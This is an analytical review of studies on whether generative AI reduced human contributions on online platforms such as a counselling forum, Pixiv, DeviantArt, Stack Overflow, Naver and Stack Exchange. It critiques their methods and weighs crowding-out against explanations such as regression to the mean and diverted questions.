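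Intrinsic crowding-out remains a plausible explanation for why the 42 counsellors cut back, and the lost likes give it some support. But regression to the mean could account for part or all of their decline. Zhang and colleagues could check this with their existing data by selecting the counsellors who replied without selling sessions in the ten weeks before mid-February 2022 and following them through the rest of that year, when there was no agent. If those counsellors also cut back by about 0.176, the agent probably had nothing to do with the decline among the original 42. If they hardly changed, the case for crowding-out would be much stronger.

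The forum was still working well after the study ended. *Predictors of Professional Responses in Nonprofit Mental Health Forums* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,572 posts from Yidianling's forum between August 2024 and July 2025. The number of posts was stable and replies always outnumbered them, though some replies may not have come from counsellors. The forum averaged about 360 posts a week, compared with nearly 1,200 across both parts of the forum in the earlier data. If the two studies cover the same platform and the same parts of it, patients were asking far fewer questions in public than before, so counsellors had fewer people to answer, regardless of their own motivation.

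## AI images on Pixiv and other art and design sites

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga-style artwork, provides far more data than the Chinese platform, where so few counsellors replied in any given week that their response to the AI agent is hard to measure. The launch of a new image generator in October 2022 led thousands of people to start uploading AI pictures to Pixiv. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) followed about 735,000 artists who had already posted on the site. After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by about 10% and bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30%, both relative to comic artists.

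### Why comics were less exposed

Anyone can view pictures on Pixiv for free and bookmark the ones they like to save them to a personal collection. Artists find bookmarks encouraging, and some earn money from the attention by selling subscriptions, commissions or printed books. On 3 October 2022 NovelAI, an American subscription service for AI-assisted writing, released an image generator that was unusually good at anime-style pictures and cost as little as ten dollars a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv carried the site's AI label. Uploaders apply this label themselves, and Pixiv uses detection software to catch false labels.

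Among comics, the figure was only 4%. A character in a comic has to look the same from one panel to the next, but the generator's output varied at random. When Kim, Jin and Lee prompted it twice for the same character playing a guitar in a business suit, the guitar straps and shirt buttons differed between the two pictures. Either picture would work as a single illustration, but they could not both appear in the same comic.

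Because of this difference, the study could use comic artists as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences design. It classified people by what they had mostly posted before the launch, giving 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists. It also compared artists who mainly drew the same franchise, such as Pokémon or Naruto, in the same month, so that a new series of a popular show would not distort the result.

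Classifying artists by their earlier posts leaves out everyone who joined later. This suits the question of crowding-out because almost none of the existing artists took up AI. Only 0.49% of the illustrators and 0.27% of the comic artists went on to post mainly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of all AI-generated content. Newcomers who used AI averaged 15 uploads a month, about ten times as many as existing illustrators. A fall in existing artists' uploads is therefore mostly a reaction to other people's use of AI. The data can't identify artists who used AI only for a first sketch, so the true number of AI users is probably somewhat higher.

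### Fewer uploads and far fewer bookmarks

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. The average illustrator uploaded about 1.6 pictures a month, so this is about one fewer picture every six months. The two groups' uploads had moved similarly in the eight months before the launch. Kim, Jin and Lee used Poisson regression, so the result is a true percentage, unlike the log figures from the counselling forum.

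Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on how the researchers adjusted for each picture's age. Attention dilution alone could produce a loss nearly this large. Suppose viewers make as many bookmarks as before and like AI and human images equally. If 22 of every 100 illustrations are AI images, the other 78 get 78% of the bookmarks, so their average falls by 22%. The confidence interval around the lower estimate runs from about 18% to 38%, so the data are compatible with a 22% loss but also with a larger one. A larger loss would mean that some viewers had lost interest in illustrations or moved on to comics.

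In either case, there is no sign that AI images attracted enough new viewers to make up for the attention they took. The loss occurred even though Pixiv introduced search filters and separate rankings for AI work in October 2022, which should have limited the loss.

Attention fell about three times as much as uploads. Most artists evidently kept drawing even though they got fewer bookmarks, as one would expect if they also enjoy the work or had been getting more recognition than they needed to keep going.

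### Franchises with many AI images and franchises with few

About a quarter of the human-made illustrations are original, and most of the rest are fan art. After the launch, AI images became common for some franchises, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*, and remained rare for others, such as the detective series *Detective Conan*. Kim, Jin and Lee measured this for each franchise by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations posted by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A value of 0.5 means that newcomers posted one AI illustration for every two illustrations the franchise received before the launch.

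They then estimated the effect on illustrators separately for each franchise and fitted a line through the results. The slope is −1.204 for bookmarks and −0.146 for uploads, both on a log scale. An increase from 0 to 0.5 in the measure goes with about 45% fewer bookmarks per illustration but only 7% fewer uploads. The relationship with bookmarks is much too strong to be plausibly due to chance. For uploads the p-value is 0.075, meaning that if there were no relationship, a slope at least this steep would turn up in about one in thirteen samples.

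Comparing franchises helps to separate the effect of competition from that of a general dislike of AI. An artist who is angry about image generators, or who expects them to replace her, has reason to stop uploading no matter which franchise she draws. If uploads fall more in franchises where AI images are more common, competition from those images is probably part of the reason.

But newcomers' AI images may explain less than half of the decline. Judging by the upload counts, they amounted to about a quarter of the earlier number of illustrations across the site. With a slope of −0.146, this implies a fall of only about 4%, compared with the overall estimate of 10.1%. The rest would have to come from something that affected illustrators in every franchise, or from a problem with the comparison group. The slope is too imprecise to tell how large that share is. Viewers also browse several franchises,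 so an artist may lose attention to AI images of characters she never draws.

The illustrators most exposed to AI changed what they posted as well as how much. Artists tag their pictures with terms such as "black hair" to help viewers find them. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags used by the most exposed 15% of illustrators were ones that later became the most common on AI images. This share then fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other illustrators. Illustrators in the most AI-heavy franchises also branched out, by 0.06 franchises a month relative to other illustrators, or one additional franchise every 17 months. Kim, Jin and Lee interpret these changes as attempts to avoid AI competition and spread the risk.

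Some of this could be regression to the mean, as in the counselling study, because the first group had used certain tags unusually often. An illustrator with very high exposure by franchise has usually concentrated on one or two franchises, so she has more room to branch out. These comparisons include only illustrators, so comic artists can't serve as a baseline for how much drift to expect. Changing tags is also easier than changing what one draws, and an artist can do it just to appear in different searches.

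### Prolific and occasional artists

The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had uploaded more than 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%, or roughly two pictures a month. The rest of the more active half cut theirs by about 7% to 10%. The less active half, who had uploaded no more than about one picture a month, increased theirs by about 7%.

Kim, Jin and Lee speculate that AI tools may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Another possible explanation is how they count inactive months. An artist is in the data only from the month of her first post to the month of her last, so the months after she quits don't count as zeros.

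Suppose an illustrator would have posted one picture in October and one in March, an average of a third of a picture a month over those six months. If AI images discourage her and she quits after October, the data include her only for October, and her average is one picture a month. Her measured rate triples even though she posted half as much. Comic artists' averages are calculated the same way, so this distorts the comparison only if illustrators were more likely to quit. If they were, some of the apparent increase among occasional artists would actually be the result of discouragement.

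Because of the counting rule, the main estimate also omits the effect of artists leaving the site. If AI drove away more illustrators than comic artists, the loss of human work was larger than 10.1%.

### Did artists with income at stake cut back more?

Kim, Jin and Lee call an artist commercial if more than half of her posts before the launch linked to a site where artists earn money. About 2% of illustrators and 9% of comic artists meet this definition. After the launch, uploads fell by 14.3% among commercial illustrators and by 9.4% among the others, so people with income at stake seem to have reacted more strongly.

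However, each percentage compares illustrators with comic artists of the same kind, and commercial comic artists had an unusually good period. Their uploads rose by 0.114 on the log scale relative to other comic artists. The changes for all four groups follow from the same regression, with non-commercial comic artists as the zero point:

| Change in uploads (log scale) | Illustrators | Comic artists | Illustrators minus comic artists |
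|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | −0.099 | 0 | −0.099 (−9.4%) |
| Commercial | −0.040 | +0.114 | −0.154 (−14.3%) |
| Commercial minus non-commercial | +0.059 | +0.114 | −0.055 |

The −0.040 for commercial illustrators is the sum of −0.099, −0.055 and 0.114. Commercial illustrators therefore did about 6% better than other illustrators. They seem to have suffered more only because commercial comic artists did so well.

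The right comparison depends on why commercial comic artists posted more. Perhaps demand for self-published work was recovering after the pandemic. If commercial illustrators would have benefited from this as much as comic artists, they missed out on a gain of 0.114, and AI reduced their posting more than it reduced hobbyists' posting. But if the recovery was mainly in comics, illustrators missed no such gain, and 14.3% overstates how much AI reduced their posting. AI could also have caused the comic artists' gain, for example if buyers turned from illustrations to comics. The paper doesn't explain the increase, and the benchmark is only about 5,600 commercial comic artists. The −0.055 that separates the two percentages is also only marginally significant.

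It is more certain that non-commercial illustrators, who make up over 97% of all illustrators, cut back relative to non-commercial comic artists. Lost income is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of the explanation, because the definition of "non-commercial" includes artists who sell only occasionally, advertise elsewhere or hope to find customers later.

### Designers competing for prizes

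If commercial illustrators did hold up better than hobbyists, competition may have led them to work harder, as it may have for the counsellors who increased their effort. *Threatened by AI* (Lysyakov and Viswanathan, 2023) offers better evidence on how people respond when they are working for money. It examines a site where clients run logo contests and the best design wins a cash award. Before the image generators of 2022 appeared, the site introduced an AI system that clients could use for simple logos instead of running a contest. *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (Maryland Smith Research, 2022) quotes Viswanathan as saying that the system took over a significant amount of the simpler work.

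Some designers who had mainly entered contests for simple logos left the platform, while others kept entering those contests. Designers with experience in more complex work moved towards contests that the AI system could not replace. Successful designers submitted substantially more entries to each contest, and their designs became more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests, but the quality of their work did not change.

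The successful designers' response fits contest theory, in which people with a good chance of winning work harder when competition increases. However, the AI system entered no contests itself. It reduced the number of prizes, and designers who moved to other contests would have met more human rivals there. The successful designers may have worked harder because of those rivals or to replace lost income. The study also covers only designers active both before and after the AI system arrived, so its results on effort leave out anyone who quit immediately.

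On Pixiv, a hobbyist who likes drawing a particular character has a harder time moving away from AI competition. She doesn't draw for money, so she can't simply switch to better-paid work.

### How good a benchmark are comic artists?

Comic artists are an imperfect benchmark, partly because they also faced some AI competition. For about 21% of them, illustrations make up more than 40% of posts. Losing attention on those illustrations may have discouraged them too, which would make the effect on illustrators look smaller than it was.

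The bias could also run the other way. If viewers tired of AI illustrations began reading more comics after the launch, part of the 30% gap in bookmarks would reflect extra bookmarks for comics rather than lost ones for illustrations. The comparison of uploads would be similarly biased if the extra readers encouraged comic artists to post more.

The Comic Market, the largest fair for self-published comics and fan works, also complicates the bookmark comparison. In August 2022, before the launch, it held its first summer event since the pandemic break. Bookmarks for comics and illustrations diverged that month, and Kim, Jin and Lee think this was probably because comic artists were promoting what they planned to sell. If interest in comics stayed high after the fair, part of the later gap is unrelated to AI. Uploads did not diverge before the launch, so the upload estimate is more trustworthy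 in this respect.

The analysis ends in March 2023 because Pixiv began to restrict bulk uploads of AI images that May, so it covers only six months of competition from an early generator. Later generators may be able to keep a character consistent from panel to panel, and comic artists would then no longer be a usable comparison group.

### Lost recognition or an objection to AI?

The evidence from Pixiv fits intrinsic crowding-out better than the evidence from the counselling forum does. People with little or no visible income from their art posted less, and each of their pictures got less attention. But nobody asked the artists why they posted less, and a bookmark can indicate both appreciation and a possible future customer. Artists may also leave because they are disgusted to see AI images fill their favourite franchise, regardless of how many bookmarks their own work gets. Kim, Jin and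 Lee also could not observe what artists posted elsewhere, so a fall in uploads does not prove that people drew less.

Anger at AI companies for training models on artists' work played a larger part on DeviantArt, one of the biggest art sites. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made everything on the site available for training it. Two days later the company announced that it had reversed the default, but the protests continued, and artists sued it in January 2023.

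In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls, which image generators can't easily replace. The site had featured work by all of them, and none had labelled any of their work as AI-generated. The table shows how digital artists' results changed relative to craft artists', with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

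| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Works posted on DeviantArt, all artists | −21% | −34% to −6% |
| Works posted on DeviantArt, artists with a business or professional Instagram account | −24% | −42% to 0% |
| Works posted on Instagram, same artists | −6% | −18% to +8% |
| Views per work on DeviantArt | +2% | −24% to +37% |
| Favourites per work on DeviantArt | −6% | −21% to +12% |

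These figures come from Poisson regressions. An ordinary linear regression gives a smaller fall in works posted, of 12%, which could be chance.

Artists seem to have held work back from DeviantArt while continuing to post on Instagram. Lin found no clear loss of attention to explain this and concludes that the artists were worried about AI training. This is plausible, but artists who just disliked sharing a site with so many AI images would also have posted less on DeviantArt and kept using Instagram. The evidence on attention is also less clear than the Poisson results suggest, because a linear regression shows a 22% drop in favourites per work. Lin attributes this drop to a small number of extremely popular works.

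Objections to training are easier to isolate on Unsplash, where Peukert and colleagues found a 40% cut in uploads that began before AI images could compete with photographers. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, Esade's summary of the study, adds that photographers whose images were in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that rules out AI training. They may have wanted the protection, the income or both. Like those who studied Pixiv, the researchers did not ask people for their reasons.

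Kim, Jin and Lee argue that the declines on DeviantArt and Unsplash were larger than on Pixiv because the studies of those two sites covered unusually productive and popular people. This explanation doesn't fit DeviantArt very well. Before DreamUp, the digital artists in Lin's study posted about 1.4 works a month, slightly fewer than the average Pixiv illustrator. They were more popular than average, but Lin found no consistent sign that the most popular among them cut back more than the rest.

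Consent may explain the difference at least as well. Unsplash and DeviantArt themselves made members' work available for training, so members who withheld new work were responding directly to the site. NovelAI was an outside company, so artists had less reason to punish Pixiv. But the confidence intervals for Pixiv and DeviantArt overlap, so the gap between 10% and 21% may be due to chance.

Artists can also react to an AI tool before it has produced much competition. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) studied two Chinese art sites that made opposite decisions about AI in early 2023. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI images. An earlier version of the study, which Lin cites, estimated the decline on Lofter at 40% to 50% and found that the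 decline continued after the site removed the generator.

Lofter had taken the tool offline after two days, so its images are unlikely to have drawn much attention away from human work. Huang and colleagues conclude that artists were responding to what they inferred from the launch about the site's commitment to human creators and the competition to come. In their posts, artists complained about copyright infringement, the poor quality of AI images and the risk of being replaced. An artist who expects to be ignored in future has less reason to build a following now, even if her current drawings get as many likes as ever. Such expectations could also account for the part of the Pixiv decline that the number of AI images in each franchise does not explain.

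## The decline of Stack Overflow: fewer questions or less willing experts

Programmers have posted far fewer questions on Stack Overflow since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers and journalists often cite the site as a community that AI has damaged, but the case is hard to interpret. Volunteers can only answer questions that other people post, so they would now write fewer answers even if they were as keen to help as ever.

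Most of the decline looks like diversion. It is much less certain that experts have also become less willing to answer.

### How far activity has fallen

Activity on Stack Overflow was falling before ChatGPT. According to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), weekly questions and answers fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release.

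To estimate how much of the decline ChatGPT caused, they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users mostly lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites too, so the true effect may have been larger.

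Other early estimates are similar. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that questions fell by 14% on average and by 28% by May 2023. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found fewer visits and questions on Stack Overflow, but no decline in Reddit's developer communities.

These figures are now out of date. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks questions about 30 programming languages through the end of November 2025. By then, people were posting about 80% fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted, and questions had declined for all 30 languages.

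### The missing questions

The number of questions fell fastest where AI was likely to be most useful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared 69 programming languages and found that those used most on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to lose the most activity on Stack Overflow (correlation −0.45). Han and colleagues found a similar pattern over the longer period. Language models are trained on more text about popular programming languages, so they usually answer questions about them better. A general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would not easily produce this pattern.

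The Reddit result also suggests diversion. Developers there had the same access to ChatGPT, so if AI had made them less interested in talking to one another, activity on Reddit should have fallen too. But the comparison is loose, because people also go to Reddit for opinions and company, and a chatbot is a weaker substitute for those than for help fixing code.

Few of the Python questions now asked on Stack Overflow are easy. Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python questions a day, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after, and had a language model sort all 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

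The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the researchers checked the model against only 124 questions. These were the questions, out of 324, on which all four human judges agreed, so they were presumably the clearest cases. A cruder measure of difficulty, based on the number of decision points in the code that people posted, rose by only 4.9% relative to its earlier trend across 13 programming languages.

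The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If the total has fallen by 80%, there are now 20 questions for every 100 posted before. About 11 of them are advanced, down from 15, and about one is basic, down from 33. So even a volunteer who only enjoys hard problems has fewer to choose from.

### A test for the two causes

The number of answers per question gives a rough check on whether people are taking their questions elsewhere or volunteers are becoming less willing to answer. The ratio should hold steady or rise if people are only taking their easier questions elsewhere, and fall if volunteers are losing motivation.

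Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, turns this idea into a model. Each volunteer can deal with one question at a time, and there are more questions than volunteers. The share of questions that volunteers resolve is then

$$\text{share resolved} = \frac{V}{Q}\times p$$

where $V$ is the number of volunteers, $Q$ is the number of questions, and $p$ is the chance that a volunteer who comes across a question answers it. Diversion lowers $Q$, so the share rises. It can also raise $p$, because the remaining questions are more novel and volunteers in the model like adding something new to the public archive. The share can fall only if enough volunteers leave to outweigh both effects.

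Some invented numbers show how many that is:

| | Questions | Volunteers | Chance of answering | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| Fewer questions, all volunteers stay | 70 | 60 | 55% | 47% |
| Fewer questions, many volunteers leave | 70 | 36 | 55% | 28% |

In this example, the site has to lose 22 of its 60 volunteers before the share of questions resolved drops below its old level. Within the model, a fall in both the number of questions and the share resolved would therefore be strong evidence that volunteers had left.

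Sun's paper is theoretical and contains no estimates from Stack Overflow data. In its numerical example, AI reduces the long-run size of the public archive from 2.64 units to 1.55, but these figures only illustrate the model. Sun leaves open whether the share of resolved questions on Stack Overflow has fallen.

Even a clear fall in contributions would not prove that volunteers had lost their motivation. In Sun's model, volunteers leave because AI makes their own work more productive, so they give up more by spending an hour on the forum. The enjoyment and reputation they get from answering do not change, so this is not intrinsic crowding-out, and displaying human answers more prominently would do little to bring them back.

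The test can also mislead if AI changes the mix of easy and hard questions, because Sun assumes that both take volunteers the same effort on average. Suppose easy questions get an answer after one hour and hard ones after twelve. On a site where 60% of questions are easy, the median wait is one hour. If people take most of the easy questions to AI instead, so that only 20% of those left on the site are easy, the median rises to twelve hours, even though volunteers are no slower or less willing to answer. A fair test would compare questions of equal difficulty before and after ChatGPT's release.

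### Applying the test

Rough calculations from early estimates suggest that the loss of questions explains at least half of the loss of answers in the first six months, and perhaps nearly all of it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by 10% and all posts by 15%. Since questions make up about 42% of posts, this implies that answers fell by about 19%, or a tenth fewer answers per question. But if questions fell by 14%, as *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates, answers fell by about 16% and answers per question by only 2%. The margins of error are wide enough to allow either result.

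Experts did not withdraw more than other users. The next table shows how posts changed relative to the Russian and mathematics forums, grouped by how much the user had already posted.

| Author's earlier posts | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

Burtch and colleagues, however, found the losses concentrated among newer users. Nobody has resolved this disagreement, but neither study shows experts leaving first.

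The two most experienced groups did cut their answers by more than their questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that fewer developers now see each answer, so writing one brings less visibility. Diversion would then be reducing recognition, much as the block of Chinese Wikipedia did by removing readers. However, their data on votes don't support this explanation, because votes per post in the first five weeks after posting did not change detectably. But an answer on Stack Overflow may attract readers from search engines for years, and a five-week count would miss the loss of those later readers.

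### Askers who answer, and answerers who stop

The September 2026 study by Kim and colleagues classifies people by what they posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. Anyone with at least ten posts counts as a "producer" if 80% or more were answers, and as a "consumer" if 80% or more were questions. After the release, consumers asked fewer questions and wrote more answers, while producers wrote fewer answers.

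Producers' average output immediately fell by about 0.22 answers a week; a year earlier, it was 3.76. These averages must cover only people who posted in a given week, because if all of the roughly 20,000 producers had written 3.76 answers a week, they would have produced three times as many as the whole site did. The estimate therefore misses anyone who stopped posting completely.

A similar problem affects the rise in consumers' answers. Before the release, 7,308 consumers wrote at least one answer. In the following year only 3,413 did, of whom 611 had not answered before. Those who answered in both years wrote 2.75 answers each, compared with 2.77 before. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the average rose largely because many people who seldom answered had left. ChatGPT did not lead askers in general to start answering questions.

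Regression to the mean may explain part of the change in both groups, as it may for the 42 counsellors on the Chinese platform. Even without ChatGPT, consumers would probably have shifted towards answering and producers away from it once the classification period ended, which was the day ChatGPT came out. Kim and colleagues show that their results hold for other cut-offs, but any cut-off has this problem. They could test for regression to the mean by repeating the analysis with a false release date a year or two earlier.

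Sun cites a 2025 study by Li in which the most active answerers on Stack Overflow reduced their activity disproportionately after ChatGPT's release. This would fit a loss of experts, but regression to the mean could also produce it.

### A smaller site where answers did get slower

Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, comes closer to the pattern in Sun's model. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83. The same volunteers should have been able to reply sooner with nearly 90% fewer questions to answer.

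Harder questions could explain some of this, but the site had clearly lost experts, and they began leaving well before ChatGPT. People with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022. The share of answered questions for which the asker accepted an answer also fell by 19.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, then by only 5 more by 2025. Someone who looked only at the years since ChatGPT could easily blame AI for a decline that was already far advanced.

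### Do experts leave because they no longer stand out?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland offers a motivational explanation. When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, readers find it harder to recognise real expertise, and the people who have invested most in their knowledge lose the most. Ching calls this "signal compression". According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for the working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling*. Low-reputation users tended to leave first. High-reputation users left at an accelerating rate that gradually approached the rate for low-reputation users, which did not speed up in the same way.

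TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* says that the best contributors are leaving "in droves". This overstates the finding, because the experts' exit rate was approaching that of other users but had not exceeded it.

A study of departures also can't show why people left. InfrastructureNews quotes Ching saying that experts leave because their expertise "is no longer distinct from a chatbot's answer", but it describes no survey or other measure of what they felt. The experts may have left because they had fewer questions to answer, because AI made their paid work more rewarding, or because they disliked the site's moderation, which TechRadar mentions as a long-standing complaint.

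A shortage of questions could even produce the acceleration. Suppose a researcher counts volunteers as gone after three months without a post. An occasional volunteer who posts once a month on average, at random times, has about a 5% chance of being silent for three months. If the number of questions she can answer halves and she still answers the same fraction, that chance rises to 22%. A committed volunteer who posts four times a month starts with almost no chance of a three-month silence, and her chance is still only about 0.2% after questions have halved. It reaches 5% once three quarters of the questions are gone. Occasional volunteers therefore appear to leave first and committed ones at a growing rate later, even though everyone is as willing to answer as before. How much this affects Ching's result depends on how long a volunteer must be silent to be counted as gone.

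Kim and colleagues found that the share of producers' answers that askers accepted rose by 2.3 percentage points at the release, while the share for consumers fell by 2 points. The opposite should have happened if expert answers had become hard to tell from ordinary ones. An asker who can run the suggested code has a good way to recognise an expert, but later readers and potential employers may judge by appearances, so signal compression could still reduce the reputation an expert gains outside the site.

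### Answering more with AI's help

AI can also make answering easier. In *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, Shan and Qiu (2025) used difference-in-differences to study how using ChatGPT affected people's answers on Stack Overflow. Users wrote more answers per day, and their answers were shorter and easier to read. Shan and Qiu attribute this to learning from the AI. The number of answers rose less with intensive use, which they attribute to the mental effort of making sense of so much AI output.

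This doesn't contradict the overall decline, since a minority can answer more while the site as a whole shrinks. It also doesn't show that people became more motivated. A volunteer who used to write five answers at 20 minutes each might now write eight at eight minutes each, which is more answers but only 64 minutes of work instead of 100. People also choose whether to use AI, and those who are about to answer more questions may be the most likely to use it.

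Some of the additional answers may be AI-generated, even though Stack Overflow banned such content within a week of ChatGPT's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) finds that words typical of language models became more common on the network's code-heavy sites. Regular authors contributed to the rise as well as newcomers. Among the 9,573 regular authors, who had posted at least three answers in both the year before the release and the year after, the rise was about 60% as large as on the sites overall. AI-written answers by regular authors would hide part of any fall in human effort.

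### When readers hardly notice the difference

It is hard to study how readers treat AI answers on Stack Overflow because people who post them have a reason to hide their use of AI. Shin and Son (2026), in *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, examined Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question-and-answer site. They trained a detector on 50,000 answers written before ChatGPT and 50,000 written by AI, then applied it to 1.46 million answers from late 2020 to 2025. It flagged 75,558, or about 5%, as AI-written. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged just under 1% of human answers. At that rate, humans would have written about 14,000 of the flagged answers, so the true number may be closer to 63,000.

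The share of AI answers peaked at 26.9% in the third quarter of 2023 and has since varied between about 8% and 21%. Askers selected 42.8% of AI answers as the best reply, compared with 43.9% of human answers, and upvotes and downvotes hardly differed. Comments on AI answers were somewhat more positive.

These results make signal compression more plausible on a general site, where askers often can't test an answer as they can test code. They also suggest attention dilution. If askers were equally receptive to AI answers at the peak, about a quarter of all best-answer selections in those three months went to machine-written text. Not all of these would otherwise have gone to human volunteers, because some of the questions might have gone unanswered. Shin and Son found evidence of a possible cause of crowding-out, but they did not measure whether people then answered less.

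Many of the people who posted AI answers seem to have wanted attention. About 14% of the AI answers came from accounts with an expert badge, compared with 10% of the human answers, and the people who posted AI answers were slightly less likely to hide their profiles. Badge holders can sell consultations and courses on Naver, and well-rated answers help advertise them. This looks like competitive effort, except that AI does much of the work. Volunteers with nothing to sell must compete for readers with professionals who can post far more than they could write themselves.

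Experts may still find questions better suited to them than to an AI. The most-viewed questions on Naver have shifted from basic facts towards complicated troubleshooting and requests for opinions and personal experience.

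## Bans on AI answers at Stack Exchange

If AI answers discourage volunteers, removing them should bring human effort back. Stack Overflow and some other Stack Exchange communities banned AI answers soon after ChatGPT's release, which made it possible to test this. In small communities on non-technical subjects, people wrote more answers after the ban, but mainly because others asked more questions. On Stack Overflow, both questions and answers fell, though the ban may have contributed little to the decline.

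### How the bans worked

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after its release (Shan, Pienta and Thatcher, *Investigating the Relative Impact of Generative AI vs. Humans on Voluntary Knowledge*). By April 2023, 18 of Stack Exchange's nearly 180 communities had banned AI answers (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026, *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*). The communities' volunteer moderators, who wrote the rules, were worried about wrong answers, plagiarism and the loss of contact with real people.

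Moderators used their own judgment and detection software to look for AI answers, deleted the ones they found and sometimes suspended the users who posted them. Enforcement was patchy. In Server Fault's *ChatGPT answers not permitted*, a moderator announced deletions and suspensions but added that the site's moderators had little time to investigate.

The bans nevertheless seem to have reduced AI answers. Ma and colleagues ran a detector on 230,000 answers from across the network and counted an answer as AI-generated if the detector gave a probability above 90%. By that measure, 3.6% of the answers were AI-generated. Before the bans, the share was about the same in communities that went on to ban AI answers as in those that didn't. It then dropped sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

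The true share of AI-generated answers on Stack Overflow is unknown. Shan and colleagues flagged 16,715 of 60,668 answers (28%) from the site's five days without a ban as AI-generated. That share is probably much too high, because the texts averaged only 28 words and the detector needs longer ones. The total of 60,668 is also more than twice what the site's usual volume would suggest, so the data may include comments as well as answers.

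### More questions, but fewer quick solutions

Ma and colleagues compared 15 of the communities that banned AI answers with 85 that did not, from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as age, activity and subject, and used difference-in-differences. They counted questions and answers, and measured how often askers accepted an answer posted within eight hours, the network's average time for accepted answers.

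| Change after a ban | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per week (log scale) | +0.130 | +0.060 | +0.224 |
| Answers per question (log scale) | −0.006 | −0.040 | +0.026 |
| Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours (percentage points) | −3.3 | −0.7 | −6.7 |

The changes in questions and in quickly accepted answers are statistically significant for all communities combined and for communities outside science and technology. None of the changes in science and technology communities is statistically significant. Ma and colleagues describe the fall in quickly accepted answers as 3.3%, but it is 3.3 percentage points. Only about 17% of questions got an accepted answer that quickly, so the relative fall is about a fifth.

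These communities are small. Judging by the regression constants, a typical one went from about 15 questions a week to 17, and a typical non-technical one from 9 to 11. The increase is relative to communities without a ban, so if questions were falling everywhere because people were turning to ChatGPT, a ban may only have slowed the fall.

The average result across all communities depends on the estimation method. Communities adopted bans at different times, which can bias ordinary difference-in-differences because it partly uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. Ma and colleagues found no clear effect across all communities when they used a method that avoids this problem. The results persisted outside science and technology, where questions rose by 0.168 on the log scale and the share with a quickly accepted answer fell by 11.4 points.

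Even that finding rests on only some of the 15 communities. The typical community had only about five weeks of data from before its ban, and those weeks included Christmas. If the communities with bans usually recover more strongly in January, that recovery would look like an effect of the bans. Ma and colleagues found no effect in a placebo test, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Did people write more answers?

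Outside science and technology, people probably did write more answers after the bans. Suppose a typical non-technical community starts with 8.8 questions a week and 1.29 answers per question, or 11.3 answers a week. If AI writes 3.6% of these, people write the other 10.9. After the ban there are 11.2 questions a week. With the same number of answers per question, that makes 14.5 answers, all written by people if the ban works perfectly.

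In that case, human answers have risen by a third, from 10.9 to 14.5 a week. But about 3.1 of the 3.6 additional answers exist only because there are more questions, and at most 0.5 come from people filling the gap that AI left. This demand expansion gives little reason to think that volunteers became keener to answer any particular question. Likewise, in Ma and colleagues' own analysis, total answers rose in non-technical communities, but the increase was no longer distinguishable from zero once they controlled for the number of questions.

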